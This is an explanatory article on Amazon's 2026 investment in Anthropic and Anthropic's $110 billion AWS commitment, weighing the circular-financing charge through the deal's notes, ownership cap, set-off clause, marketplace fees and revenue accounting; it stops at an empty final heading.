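# Amazon's investment in Anthropic and Anthropic's spending on Amazon's cloud: the circular financing debate

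## The April 2026 deal and the charge of circularity

Amazon Web Services (AWS) is the division of Amazon that rents out computing power. Anthropic, a San Francisco company, makes the Claude family of AI models and needs enormous amounts of that power. On 20 April 2026, Amazon and Anthropic announced an agreement. Amazon invested $5 billion in Anthropic that day and agreed to invest up to $20 billion more later, while Anthropic committed to spending more than $100 billion on AWS over ten years. Critics said almost immediately that Amazon was paying a customer to buy from it, an arrangement known as circular financing.

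Anthropic gets up to 5 gigawatts of computing capacity in return for its commitment. The industry measures data centres by the electricity they draw, and a large nuclear plant produces about 1 gigawatt, as GeekWire noted. The capacity will run on the second through fourth generations of Trainium, the AI chip Amazon designs as an alternative to Nvidia's, and Anthropic has an option on later generations. Anthropic expected nearly 1 gigawatt by the end of 2026. It attributed the purchase to demand, saying that its run-rate revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) had passed $30 billion, up from about $9 billion at the end of 2025, and that Claude had become less reliable at busy hours.

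Amazon's announcement said that the later $20 billion depends on "certain commercial milestones", a condition that Anthropic's announcement omits. Amazon began its paragraph on the investment with the word "Separately". Ten days later Roytburg (2026), in *Google and Amazon’s biggest profit driver last quarter was their Anthropic stakes*, reported that the company likewise described its investment in Anthropic as separate from their commercial relationship. This is a little hard to reconcile with a single announcement and a set of commercial milestones. Still, two transactions can depend on each other without either being improper, and most of the argument since April has been about what effect the dependence has.

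### Investor, supplier, shop and rival

Amazon has held a stake in Anthropic since 2023 and had invested $8 billion before the April deal. It also supplies much of the compute (chips, servers and electricity) that Anthropic uses to train and run its AI models. Anthropic was already using more than a million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips in April, and its engineers talk almost daily with Amazon's chip designers about the next generations. Amazon also sells access to Claude through Bedrock, the AWS service that offers models from several developers. More than 100,000 customers run Claude there, and Amazon's own programmers build with it.

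Amazon also competes with Anthropic. It develops its own Nova models, though it has "struggled to generate buzz" around them, according to Reuters' *Amazon to invest up to $25 billion in Anthropic* (2026). Two months before the April deal, Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in Anthropic's main rival, OpenAI, alongside a $100 billion cloud agreement. GeekWire therefore described Amazon as running "the same playbook" with both labs.

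The main dates are these:

- Autumn 2023: Amazon commits up to $4 billion to Anthropic.
- November 2024: Amazon commits a second $4 billion, the subject of *AI Power Couple Recommits*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.
- November 2025: Microsoft agrees to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, which agrees to buy $30 billion of Microsoft's cloud capacity.
- February 2026: Anthropic raises $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon to Invest an Additional $5 Billion in Anthropic* (2026).
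- 20 April 2026: Amazon and Anthropic announce the new deal. Within days Alphabet, Google's parent company, commits up to $40 billion more to Anthropic.
- 26 October 2026: Anthropic publishes its prospectus, the document that a company files with the US securities regulator before it sells shares to the public. Amazon has by now invested $18 billion, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026) reported from Amazon's own filing.
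- 10 November 2026: Anthropic files an amended prospectus, which Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding it Up*, compared with the filings of its partners.
- 19 November 2026: Anthropic's shares begin trading on the Nasdaq exchange. The sale raises $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). From an offer price of $83 the shares open at $111.50, a jump that Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, covered as it happened. They end the day just over $97, as Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, reported.

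### What the critics said

The charge reached the headlines within a day. Ars Technica's *Anthropic gets $5B investment from Amazon* (2026) ended its title with "will use it to buy Amazon chips". The Decoder's *Amazon pours $33B into Anthropic, which promises to spend $100B right back* added Amazon's earlier $8 billion to the new money, and warned that such deals work in the long run only if AI revenue keeps pace with the spending. The Next Web's *Amazon puts up to $25 billion more into Anthropic* described the loop directly: "Amazon funds Anthropic, and Anthropic spends that capital on Amazon's infrastructure." The same article qualified the loop's size, noting that most of Amazon's money was conditional and that the $100 billion was a pledge on which Anthropic had not yet paid anything.

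Four months before the April deal, when Amazon was discussing a $10 billion investment in OpenAI, Fortune (2025) described the same mechanism. It quoted Charles Fitzgerald, an investor who writes about cloud companies, who called the arrangement "a fake deal" or, more politely, a framework. He doubted that the customer would ever have the money for what it had promised to buy. Anthropic's promise turned out to be firmer, at least on paper. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, found in the amended prospectus that Anthropic owes Amazon $110.0 billion whether or not it uses the capacity.

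Ed Zitron made the harshest version of the charge about two weeks after the announcement, in *Premium*, an essay whose full title calls the story of demand for AI compute a lie. Zitron counted up to $65 billion in new pledges to Anthropic from Amazon and Google, and argued that no supplier does this when real demand exists. By his estimate, Anthropic accounted for $12 billion of the $15 billion a year that Amazon was then earning from AI. Extending the argument to the whole industry, he called OpenAI and Anthropic's spending on compute "effectively three companies feeding themselves money", arguing that the two buy nearly all AI compute and can do so only because cloud companies and venture investors keep giving them cash.

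Some of Zitron's evidence was already out of date when he used it. He cited projections that Anthropic would take in $18 billion in 2026. Even if its run rate stayed at $30 billion, Anthropic would take in about $21 billion from 20 April to the end of December alone. This weakens the picture of a customer with hardly any business of its own, but it doesn't refute his argument, since a company can grow quickly and still depend on its suppliers' money.

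The criticism runs together at least three claims, and they need different evidence.

One charge is that Amazon funds its own sales. As a matter of arithmetic, this depends on how much Amazon has paid in, how much Anthropic has spent at AWS, and what other money Anthropic had at the time. Corey Quinn, who advises companies on their AWS bills, also asked how much of the investment comes as AWS credits, a question that Malik (2026) picked up in *AMZN Stock Extends Gains Overnight On Anthropic Boost*. Anthropic can spend credits only at AWS, but it can spend cash on salaries or at Google. Once that cash is mixed with money from other sources, nobody can tell which dollar paid which bill. The arithmetic can therefore give only an upper limit on how much of the AWS spending Amazon's money covered.

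Zitron also makes a historical version of this claim, arguing that without the early $8 billion from Amazon and $3 billion from Google, Anthropic could never have grown large enough to spend tens of billions on their clouds. He may well be right, but the same is true of most companies that began with investors' money, and we can infer little from it about whether the people who pay for Claude today are real customers who have a use for it.

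Critics also claim that the arrangement makes reported results look better. Their strongest evidence came on 29 April, when Amazon announced first-quarter net income of $30.3 billion, up 77 percent, and disclosed that the figure included a pre-tax gain of $16.8 billion on its Anthropic stake. (The two numbers are not directly comparable, because net income is after tax.) Amazon recorded the gain without selling any of the stake. It raised the recorded value of its investment after Anthropic's February funding round and the conversion of some of its loans to Anthropic into shares. Robert Willens, a tax and accounting consultant, told Roytburg that the accounting itself was uncontroversial, but he was interested that Amazon and Alphabet can "control or influence the value of one of their own assets" by doing business with Anthropic.

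Writing in ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication, Hera Hyeonseo Lee argued that a dollar Amazon invests in Anthropic "does double duty" because it comes back as cloud revenue and also grows as a shareholding whose growth Amazon reports as profit. Lee conceded that outside investors set the price in each funding round after their own checks, but she argued that they already have Amazon's commitments in view when they do, so the circularity is "partial, but it is real".

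The television commentator Jim Cramer had taken the opposite view on the night of the deal. In a post that Malik quoted, he wrote that circular deals exist to puff up earnings and that "no earnings are being puffed here". Amazon did report a gain in its results nine days later, but it came from events before the end of March, not from the April deal.

The broadest claim is that deals of this kind hold up an AI bubble. Alberto Romero's *How the AI Industry Runs on Its Own Money*, published in early May, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic together account for roughly half of the backlog of more than $2 trillion at Microsoft, Oracle, Google and Amazon. The cloud companies use this backlog, which is sales under contract but not yet delivered, to justify their construction budgets, even though they finance those two customers themselves. *Merry-go-round of dog chasing his tail* (2026), on the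 IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog, raised the same worry about profits. It reported that "other income", made up largely of gains on private AI companies, supplied nearly 60 percent of the combined net income of Alphabet and Amazon in the first quarter. If the valuations fell, the post added, the losses would pass through the same accounts and reach the index funds that hold Americans' retirement savings.

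Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had defended such deals the previous December, and Romero quotes him at length. Amodei describes one side as having capital and wanting to sell chips, and the other as "pretty confident they'll have the revenue at the right time" but without $50 billion at hand. This directly answers Zitron, who takes a supplier's investment as proof that demand is missing. In Amodei's account, the demand is coming but the data centre has to be built first. Romero grants that the deals are legal and logical, but he doubts the buyer's confidence about revenue, and only years of revenue from customers outside the loop could settle that doubt.

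One of these claims can be true while another is false. If Anthropic paid every AWS bill out of its customers' subscriptions, Amazon would not be funding its own sales, yet it would still report a gain each time investors raised Anthropic's valuation. If Amazon's money did cover a large share of the bills, that arrangement between two companies would still fall well short of a bubble.

### Circular financing, vendor financing and round-tripping

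Malik defined a circular deal as one that loops revenue back and inflates growth "without real independent demand". This definition assumes from the start that the demand isn't real. In the neutral sense, circular financing is any arrangement in which a supplier puts money into a customer that then buys from the supplier. Whether the demand is real is a separate question, and a hypothetical example shows why it matters.

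In a simple example, a supplier invests $10 in a customer in exchange for shares. The customer then buys $40 of goods, which cost the supplier $30 to make. The supplier books $40 of revenue and $10 of profit on the sale. The $10 investment could have covered at most a quarter of the bill, so the customer got at least $30 elsewhere. The April deal has the same ratio of investment to spending if Amazon invests its full $25 billion and Anthropic spends $100 billion. How well the supplier has really done depends on whether the goods exist, whether the customer has other income, and what the shares turn out to be worth.

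| What happens | Revenue | Cost of goods | Gain or loss on the $10 of shares | Supplier's true result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real goods, customer has other income, shares worth $10 | $40 | $30 | $0 | +$10 |
| The same, shares worth $25 | $40 | $30 | +$15 | +$25 |
| The same, shares worth $4 | $40 | $30 | −$6 | +$4 |
| Real goods, customer has no other income, shares worthless | $10 | $7.50 | −$10 | −$7.50 |
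| No goods, the $10 goes out and comes back, shares worthless | $10 | $0 | −$10 | $0 |

If the shares are worth the $10 the supplier paid, it has made an ordinary sale and an ordinary investment. If they are worth $4, the supplier has overpaid by $6, which is in effect a hidden discount: it sold $40 of goods for $34, and $34 would be the more accurate revenue figure. If they are worth $25, the supplier has gained $15 on the shares and earns more from owning the customer than from selling to it.

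The critics are worried about the customer without other income. It can buy only $10 of goods, using the $10 the supplier invested in it. The supplier gets its cash back, but it has given up goods that cost it $7.50 and holds shares in a company that sells nothing. This is dangerous for anyone reading the accounts because the revenue appears in the first year, while the loss on the shares may appear years later and on a different line.

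Vendor financing is when a supplier gives a customer loans, guarantees or investment to help it buy the supplier's products. All the cases except the sham one are forms of it. Carmakers routinely do this when they lend to car buyers. Had the $10 been a loan, the supplier would get it back with interest if the customer prospered but could lose it if the customer failed. Makers of telephone equipment lost money this way after the boom of the late 1990s.

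The table's last row is round-tripping, in which the supplier's money goes out and comes back with no real purchase behind it. The supplier ends up where it started, except that it has reported $10 of sales. Some of the angrier commentary in April came close to alleging this. Lee, who thinks the accounting rules need changing, says nobody has committed fraud. The physical evidence supports her, since Anthropic trains Claude and serves its users on more than a million of Amazon's chips. The goods are real, so the dispute is about the other two unknowns, which are where the rest of Anthropic's money comes from and what its shares are worth.

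## How Amazon's money reaches Anthropic

Amazon had paid $18 billion into Anthropic by 30 June 2026 and had agreed to provide up to $15 billion more. It lent the first $8 billion and bought shares with the next $10 billion. The remaining $15 billion becomes available in steps, as computing capacity comes online.

| | When | Amount | What Amazon gets | Paid by 30 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convertible notes | Autumn 2023 to late 2025 | $8 billion | Interest-free loans that can turn into nonvoting shares | All |
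| Series G preferred stock | April 2026 | $5 billion | Nonvoting shares | All |
| Series H preferred stock | May 2026 | $5 billion | Nonvoting shares | All |
| Financing facility | Open since April 2026 | Up to $15 billion | New notes before the listing, common stock after it | None |

### The $8 billion of notes

A convertible note is a loan that can turn into shares on agreed terms. Patel's *Amazon Anthropic* (2023) reports that Amazon's first note, in autumn 2023, was for $1.25 billion, with an option to go up to $4 billion. Amazon's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its quarterly report to the US securities regulator, gives the total as $8.0 billion, invested between the third quarter of 2023 and the fourth quarter of 2025. Amazon therefore invested everything it had pledged, finishing about a year after it announced the second $4 billion.

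Patel guessed in 2023 that the money was "likely cloud credits", which would have meant Anthropic could spend all of it only at Amazon. Amazon's later filing gives this guess little support. In it, Amazon mentions no credits and states that anything Anthropic draws from the newest facility will be cash. Amazon is less explicit about the early notes, so Quinn's question about credits is still partly open for those.

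Some of the notes turned into nonvoting preferred stock in early 2025 and early 2026. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports from the October prospectus that Anthropic still owed Amazon $6.2 billion on the notes, so less than $2 billion of the original loans had become shares.

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls Anthropic's convertible notes "already de facto converted". For most purposes this is fair, because the notes gain and lose value with Anthropic's shares. But Amazon is still a lender for the $6.2 billion it holds in notes, and can ask for that money back.

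### The April shares and their price

Amazon bought $5 billion of nonvoting preferred stock in Anthropic on 20 April. Bloomberg reported that the deal valued Anthropic at $350 billion before the new money, although other investors had offered to invest at valuations of more than $800 billion. Quartz (2026) gave the deal's valuation as $380 billion.

The $350 billion and $380 billion valuations almost certainly reflect the same share price. The $380 billion valuation in February included the $30 billion that Anthropic raised in that round, so the February investors valued the company at $350 billion before their investment. Amazon's April shares also belong to the February series. EconoTimes lists them as Series G, and Zinner as Series G-2, a class that Google had agreed to buy in March. If so, Amazon paid the same price as the February investors. If the $350 billion excluded only Amazon's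 own $5 billion, Amazon paid about 8 percent less than they did, a small difference compared with the gap between either valuation and $800 billion.

Bloomberg took the price as a sign that Amazon had won better terms than other recent investors. That is doubtful for the February investors, but Amazon paid far less than the April bidders offered. At an $800 billion valuation, the shares Amazon bought for $5 billion would have been worth about $10.5 billion. The April bids were only offers, but five weeks later investors bought in at a valuation of $900 billion before new money, which suggests the bids were realistic.

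Anthropic may have sold at half price because it had settled the terms earlier; Google's March agreement was for the same class of shares. It may also have been paying for capacity. Anthropic was short of compute in April, and the discounted shares could have been part of what it gave Amazon for priority access. In that case, the discount is a compute cost that doesn't appear on Anthropic's AWS bills, equal to about 5 percent of the $110 billion it has committed to spend there.

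Amazon seems to have underpaid for its Anthropic shares in April, so any hidden payment went from Anthropic to Amazon. That does not fit the simplest version of the critics' charge, in which the supplier gives its customer a hidden discount by overpaying for the customer's shares.

### The May shares

Anthropic (2026) announced on 28 May that it had raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, this time including the new money. Altimeter Capital, Dragoneer, Greenoaks and Sequoia Capital led the round. GIC (2026), the Singaporean state investor that co-led it, said that $15 billion of the total was investment already committed. Amazon's $5 billion was presumably part of that.

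In April, Amazon secured an option to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic's later funding rounds, with any amount it invested counting toward the $20 billion it had promised for the future. EconoTimes reported from Amazon's second-quarter filing that Amazon used this option in May, leaving $15 billion. The May investment therefore did not increase the $25 billion total announced in April, but Anthropic received $5 billion without waiting for any milestone because Amazon chose to pay early.

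Amazon also got much less for its money. Its April purchase bought roughly 1.3 percent of Anthropic, and the May purchase about 0.5 percent.

### The last $15 billion

The "commercial milestones" that Amazon announced in April are targets for delivering computing capacity, not sales targets. Ten days later, Amazon disclosed in its quarterly report that it had set up a facility of up to $20 billion, from which Anthropic could at first draw nothing. Portions become available as Amazon reaches "certain delivery milestones of compute capacity" under the two companies' cloud agreement. Zinner found in the prospectus that the remaining $15 billion comes in steps of $5 billion.

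A step would work like this:

1. Amazon brings an agreed amount of capacity online for Anthropic.
2. Up to $5 billion becomes available.
3. Anthropic decides whether to draw it.
4. If Anthropic draws, Amazon pays cash and receives new convertible notes or, now that Anthropic has listed, common stock.

Zinner describes the first step differently, writing that the money becomes available as Anthropic meets the capacity milestones. The two accounts may describe the same event, since Anthropic receives the capacity that Amazon delivers. But if Anthropic unlocked the money by taking more capacity, it would resemble a rebate for buying more, which is close to what the critics allege. Anthropic can't obtain the money just by placing orders if Amazon has to deliver the capacity first. Amazon's wording is the better guide because the company was describing its own obligation in a regulatory filing,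 and delivering capacity is the supplier's job.

Nobody outside the two companies can say how much capacity a step requires. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic blacked out the capacity units tied to Amazon's money, along with several conversion prices, in the contracts attached to its prospectus. US rules allow a company to omit terms that it treats as private or confidential and considers immaterial to investors. The nearly 1 gigawatt that Anthropic expected by the end of 2026 could release no steps, one, or more than one.

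Even with these gaps, the condition ties the investment to the cloud contract more tightly than Amazon implied with the word "Separately" in its April announcement. As new capacity arrives, Anthropic's bills grow, but it also gains access to money that could help pay them. Lending to or investing in a customer as the goods arrive is ordinary vendor financing, and the critics are right to call it that.

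Their argument is weaker when they describe the $20 billion as money Amazon hands over so that Anthropic can place an order. Anthropic made its commitment before it could draw any of this money, and Amazon has to deliver the capacity before it owes any financing. Anthropic may also decide it can raise cash more cheaply elsewhere. Amazon's description of the facility includes no requirement to spend the money at AWS, whereas Anthropic can use Broadcom's notes only for chip rent.

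### The 12 percent cap

Amazon's agreements limit its ownership of Anthropic to 12 percent. According to Zinner, the $6.2 billion of notes were supposed to convert into shares but remained loans because converting them would have taken Amazon over the limit.

A note can convert in part. Suppose Anthropic had 1,000 shares, Amazon held 110 of them, and Amazon's notes could convert into 60 more. If Anthropic issued 11 of the 60, Amazon would hold 121 of 1,011 shares, just under 12 percent. Issuing a 12th would put its stake above the 12 percent limit. The part of the notes that would have become the other 49 shares remains an interest-free loan until it can convert without exceeding the limit.

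When Anthropic sells shares to others, Amazon's percentage falls, which gives Amazon more room under the cap on its stake. Amazon can also waive the cap. The cap therefore looks more like a way for Amazon to remain a small shareholder for as long as it wants than a way to protect Anthropic from Amazon.

The 12 percent cap also does little to limit what Amazon stands to gain. INDmoney added the recorded values of Amazon's preferred stock and notes at the end of June, divided the total by Anthropic's $965 billion valuation, and got 19.7 percent. The notes made up more than half of that total. INDmoney says the percentage measures economic exposure, not share count, because the notes may convert on different terms and Amazon adjusts its valuations for restrictions on the securities.

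None of this gives Amazon votes. Amazon says it has no representative on Anthropic's board or on the trust that helps govern the company, according to *Amazon to invest additional US$5 bil in Anthropic* by Day, Metz and Ghaffary. Any influence Amazon has comes mainly from being Anthropic's supplier, reseller and creditor.

### The set-off clause

When the notes mature, Anthropic can repay any unconverted principal in cash. Amazon can instead choose a set-off, in which it keeps money it owes Anthropic under certain commercial agreements and counts that money as repayment. Amazon owes Anthropic money because it buys and resells Claude, in addition to being Anthropic's supplier.

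The table uses a hypothetical $1.0 billion note that has matured while Amazon owes Anthropic $1.2 billion for Claude. It compares cash repayment with a set-off, first when Anthropic can pay its debts and then when it can pay creditors only 20 cents on the dollar. It assumes that the set-off remains valid if Anthropic fails.

| | Amazon pays Anthropic | Anthropic pays Amazon | Net cash to Anthropic |
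|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is solvent, cash repayment | $1.2 billion | $1.0 billion | $0.2 billion |
| Anthropic is solvent, set-off | $0.2 billion | $0 | $0.2 billion |
| Anthropic can't pay in full, no set-off | $1.2 billion | $0.2 billion | $1.0 billion |
| Anthropic can't pay in full, set-off | $0.2 billion | $0 | $0.2 billion |

As long as Anthropic is solvent, the clause changes only the number of payments. If Anthropic fails, the clause leaves Amazon $0.8 billion better off and Anthropic's other creditors with $0.8 billion less to share.

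Amazon has little reason to ask for its principal back. At the end of June it recorded its Anthropic notes at $97.9 billion, roughly 16 times the $6.2 billion of principal, because they can be converted into shares at prices agreed when Anthropic was worth far less. By a rough calculation, Anthropic's valuation would have to fall about 94 percent from its May level, to around $61 billion, before repayment was worth more than conversion.

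The clause therefore offers Amazon only limited protection against the kind of collapse that Zitron and others predict, because Amazon can only withhold what it owes. If Anthropic lost most of its value because customers had stopped buying Claude, Amazon would owe it little for Claude and could withhold little.

The clause affects the money Amazon pays Anthropic for using and selling Claude, not how Anthropic pays its AWS bills. Anthropic therefore can't use it to buy compute with shares or loans.

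### What changed at the listing

Before Anthropic's listing on 19 November, a draw on the facility would have given Amazon another convertible note. Because of the listing, Amazon would now get common stock up to the 12 percent cap and an interest-free note for anything above it. That could make the money cheap for Anthropic if Amazon is close to its cap. Broadcom, by comparison, normally charges 9 percent interest on the notes that cover its chip rent.

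The listing also set an end date for Amazon's facility, which expires 30 months after a "liquidity event" such as a public offering, or around May 2029. Any step that Amazon's deliveries haven't released by then, or that Anthropic hasn't drawn, will lapse. After a share sale of $81.3 billion, Anthropic may not be in a hurry to draw, and its decision will depend largely on the price at which it would have to issue the stock.

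Amazon's shares still carry no vote. The October version of Anthropic's prospectus, *Form S-1* (2026), describes a nonvoting Class N stock held mainly by "strategic business partners", which plainly fits Amazon. When a partner sells these shares to an unaffiliated buyer, they generally become ordinary Class A shares with one vote each, so a buyer could vote Amazon's shares even though Amazon can't. Buyers wouldn't gain much control, though, because a company formed by Anthropic's founders holds 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters that go to shareholders.

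## What Anthropic must pay Amazon, and what Amazon pays Anthropic

Under a cloud contract the two companies signed in April 2026, Anthropic must spend at least $110.0 billion at AWS between May 2026 and April 2036, whether or not it uses the capacity. If it spends less, it must pay Amazon the difference, subject to adjustments and exceptions that Zinner mentions but does not explain. Anthropic can end the contract early only if Amazon seriously breaches it and does not fix the breach.

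### How firm the commitment is

Anthropic's prospectus shows that it must buy at least $110 billion of computing from AWS by April 2036 or pay Amazon the difference. If it bought only $70 billion, it would owe another $40 billion and get nothing for it. In its April announcement, Anthropic said only that it was "committing more than $100 billion". Companies use that sort of phrase loosely, and it can mean a forecast or a ceiling on what they may order.

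Anthropic can leave its contracts with Elon Musk's SpaceXAI on 90 days' notice once their initial periods end in early 2027, and it can drop any part of its Microsoft contract for which Microsoft never delivers the capacity. Zinner reports no similar right against Amazon. If Amazon delivered capacity late, Anthropic would presumably have to rely on the adjustments or argue that the delay was a serious breach.

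Spread evenly, the minimum comes to $11.0 billion a year, by Sean's arithmetic. The real payments probably start lower and rise, since Amazon hasn't built most of the capacity yet. If the companies measure shortfalls every year, one bad year would cost Anthropic money immediately, but a single count in 2036 would give it time to catch up. Press accounts of the contract give only the ten-year total.

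The contract gives Amazon a right to payment, but as Zinner points out, it can't guarantee that Anthropic will have the money. Anthropic clearly has enough for now. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17.0 billion, and at that pace, payments to Amazon of $11.0 billion a year would take about 16 percent of its annual revenue. On 30 September, Anthropic held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments, more than the ten-year minimum.

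Anthropic has committed $895.4 billion to compute and infrastructure across all its suppliers, and the minimum it must pay Amazon is about an eighth of that. Of the total, $69.8 billion falls due in the twelve months after September, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter pace. Anthropic also lost $567 million on its operations that quarter (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). It can pay for a year or two out of savings, but after that it will need revenue from customers.

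Most of Anthropic's customers pay for what they use and can cut back or leave with little or no notice. Kahn (2026) described the mismatch between these terms and Anthropic's own commitments in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, published on the day of the filing. At the end of June, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of future sales under contract, roughly a tenth of what it owes Amazon alone. It wrote in the prospectus that it must "expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments, but that it expects its growth to slow. It has started offering discounts to businesses that sign multi-year contracts with fixed minimums, and those contracts offset a small part of its own obligation.

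A strict contract doesn't settle Fitzgerald's doubt about whether such customers will ever have the money. If Anthropic's revenue collapsed, it couldn't pay the very large sum it owed Amazon, and Amazon, as a shareholder and lender, might well prefer to renegotiate.

### What Anthropic gets for the money

Besides Trainium, the commitment covers Graviton, Amazon's general-purpose processor, which handles the ordinary computing around an AI model. Anthropic said in its April announcement that it expected significant Trainium2 capacity in the second quarter of 2026 and large-scale Trainium3 capacity later in the year. Some of the new capacity is for users in Asia and Europe, and some is for running Claude inside Bedrock.

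The $110 billion minimum is unlikely to pay for all of the "up to 5 gigawatts" in the announcement. *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, an article by 龙玥 on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, reports that by early 2026 Anthropic had long-term commitments of more than $417 billion that covered 3.5 gigawatts of dedicated capacity. At that price, $110 billion would buy a little less than 1 gigawatt. The comparison is crude, because the contracts run for one to twenty years and may cover more than the 3.5 gigawatts. But the gap is wide enough to suggest that Anthropic would have to spend far more than $110 billion to use all 5 gigawatts for long.

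There seems to be no public figure for how much of this capacity Amazon had delivered by late 2026. Some had certainly arrived, because Anthropic attributed the rise in its computing costs in the first half of the year to the delivery of capacity it had committed to buy from cloud companies, but it gave no separate figure for Amazon. In the third quarter it also spent about $5 billion on short-term compute. It therefore probably needed more capacity than its long-term suppliers were providing, though the shortfall may reflect high demand for Claude as much as slow deliveries from Amazon.

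### How far Trainium ties Anthropic to Amazon

Engineers make an AI chip run fast by writing low-level code that fits its memory and arithmetic units. Code tuned for Amazon's Trainium chips won't run on a Google or Nvidia chip. Anthropic agreed to use Amazon's chips in the 2023 investment deal, so it has put about three years of this work into them and would lose much of the benefit if it left Amazon.

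However, Anthropic has also spent heavily on being able to switch between kinds of chips. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes software that assigns each job to Trainium, Google TPU, Nvidia or AMD chips, and that took Anthropic "years of significant investment" to build. A trained model is a very large collection of numbers, which a company can load onto another kind of chip once it has the right code. Anthropic already has that code, so its software seems to tie it fairly weakly to Trainium. A shortage of chips ties it more tightly, because nobody could replace more than a million Trainium2 chips at short notice.

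The minimum is probably what ties Anthropic to Amazon most strongly. Suppose Anthropic runs a job at AWS for $1.0 billion a year and another supplier offers to do it for $0.8 billion. If Anthropic is spending well above its minimum, moving the job saves $0.2 billion. If it is spending exactly the minimum, it still owes Amazon the $1.0 billion, so moving the job costs an extra $0.8 billion, and the other supplier could match Amazon only by charging nothing.

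Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its cloud suppliers compete with it, could "prioritize their own compute needs" and could learn about its business from what it orders. It has therefore begun leasing equipment in data centres that partners will build and manage for it, a project it calls Anthropic Direct. The rent is $125.2 billion over five years, more than the minimum it must pay AWS over ten years.

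### Selling Claude through AWS

A business with an AWS account can use Claude through Bedrock and pay for it on its ordinary AWS bill. Amazon collects the money and passes on Anthropic's share. Google and Microsoft sell Claude in much the same way. Diagrams of circular AI deals usually show investment going one way and compute payments going the other, but leave out the customers who buy Claude from Amazon.

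These cloud marketplaces supplied 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11 percent in 2023, according to EconoTimes. 龙玥 gives figures for the years between, which Reuters took from a confidential draft of the prospectus. The table combines the percentages with yearly revenue from Rijo (2026), *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*.

| | Anthropic's revenue | Share through cloud marketplaces | Sales through cloud marketplaces |
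|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million | 11% | about $4.5 million |
| 2024 | $386 million | 32% | about $124 million |
| 2025 | $4.6 billion | 47% | about $2.2 billion |
| First half of 2026 | $16.3 billion | 48% | about $7.8 billion |

The 11 percent is a poor starting point for a trend, since it amounts to about $4.5 million in Anthropic's first year of commercial sales. The share has hardly moved since 2025, while the sales behind it have grown enormously. (The 2025 figure covers Amazon and Google, and the 2026 figure may include Microsoft as well.)

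None of these figures separates Amazon from Google, so Amazon's share of the $7.8 billion could be anywhere from well under half to most of it. At the end of 2025, customers owed Anthropic $909 million, and the two cloud companies were collecting 60 percent of that on its behalf. Anthropic warns that a dispute or delay in those collections could hurt its cash flow, even where it has its own contract with the customer.

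### The fee

Amazon keeps part of each Claude sale it makes, and published accounts of its fee look inconsistent. Reuters calculated that Anthropic paid Amazon and Google about $351 million in 2025, or 16 cents for every dollar of Claude they sold. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Set to Pay Cloud Partners $80 Billion Through 2029* cites a report by The Information, a technology news site, that Amazon has taken about half of Anthropic's gross profit on these sales, which is what remains after Anthropic has paid AWS to run the model.

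The two accounts are consistent once the cost of running Claude is considered. Anthropic spent about 88 cents serving customers for each dollar of revenue in the first half of 2025, based on Kahn's figures, and half of the remaining 12 cents is 6 cents. A year later it spent about 15 cents, and half of the remaining 85 is more than 42 cents. If Amazon does take half of what remains, its fee per dollar of revenue rises as Claude gets cheaper to run, and one would expect an average of about 16 cents across 2025, partway through that change.

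Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 show that its fees to "channel partners", the companies that sell Claude for it, rose by $2.7 billion from a year earlier, as Haranas (2026) reported in *Anthropic Spends $2.7 Billion On Channel Partners Ahead Of IPO*. The fees were tiny a year earlier, so the total is close to $2.7 billion. That is about 35 cents for each dollar of the $7.8 billion in marketplace sales, more than double the 2025 rate.

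That calculation assumes the fees went mainly to cloud companies. Haranas writes that the expense line containing them excludes Anthropic's spending on providers such as Amazon and Google. This is right for compute, which Anthropic records separately, but it can hardly be right for sales fees. Anthropic's channel partner fees grew by $341 million in 2025, and the whole expense line was only $43 million in 2024, so the 2025 fees must have been between $341 million and $384 million. Reuters' figure of $351 million for Amazon and Google alone falls inside that range, so the cloud companies evidently received nearly all of the fees in 2025. Consulting firms and other resellers may have taken a larger share in 2026, in which case the cloud companies' rate was below 35 cents.

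Anthropic's old forecasts of its cloud spending were far too low. It once expected to pay cloud providers $1.9 billion for all of 2026, according to The Information, as quoted by Parekh in the newsletter *AI*.

### Gross and net

When a customer pays $100 for Claude through a cloud company, Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and the cloud company's cut as an expense. Accountants call this gross recording. Under net recording, Anthropic would report only what it keeps. The choice depends on which company is the "principal", the one that controls the service and is responsible for delivering it. Anthropic says it is the principal because it sets the price and provides the model. OpenAI uses net recording for some of its partner sales, as Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) describes. OpenAI has told investors that Anthropic's method inflates revenue by billions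 of dollars.

OpenAI is right about the size of the effect. If all $2.7 billion of channel fees were for marketplace sales, Anthropic would have reported about $13.6 billion of revenue in the first half of 2026 under net recording, so the gross figure is about 20 percent higher. But Anthropic's profit or loss is the same under either method. The accounting rules allow Anthropic's method if it is the principal, and a company that sets the price and supplies the product has a good case that it is.

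Amazon doesn't appear to have said how it records these sales. If Anthropic is the principal, Amazon would normally be the agent and record only its fee. But each company judges its own position, and their auditors don't have to agree. If Amazon also recorded the full price, the same $100 would appear as revenue at both companies.

### Following $100 from an AWS customer

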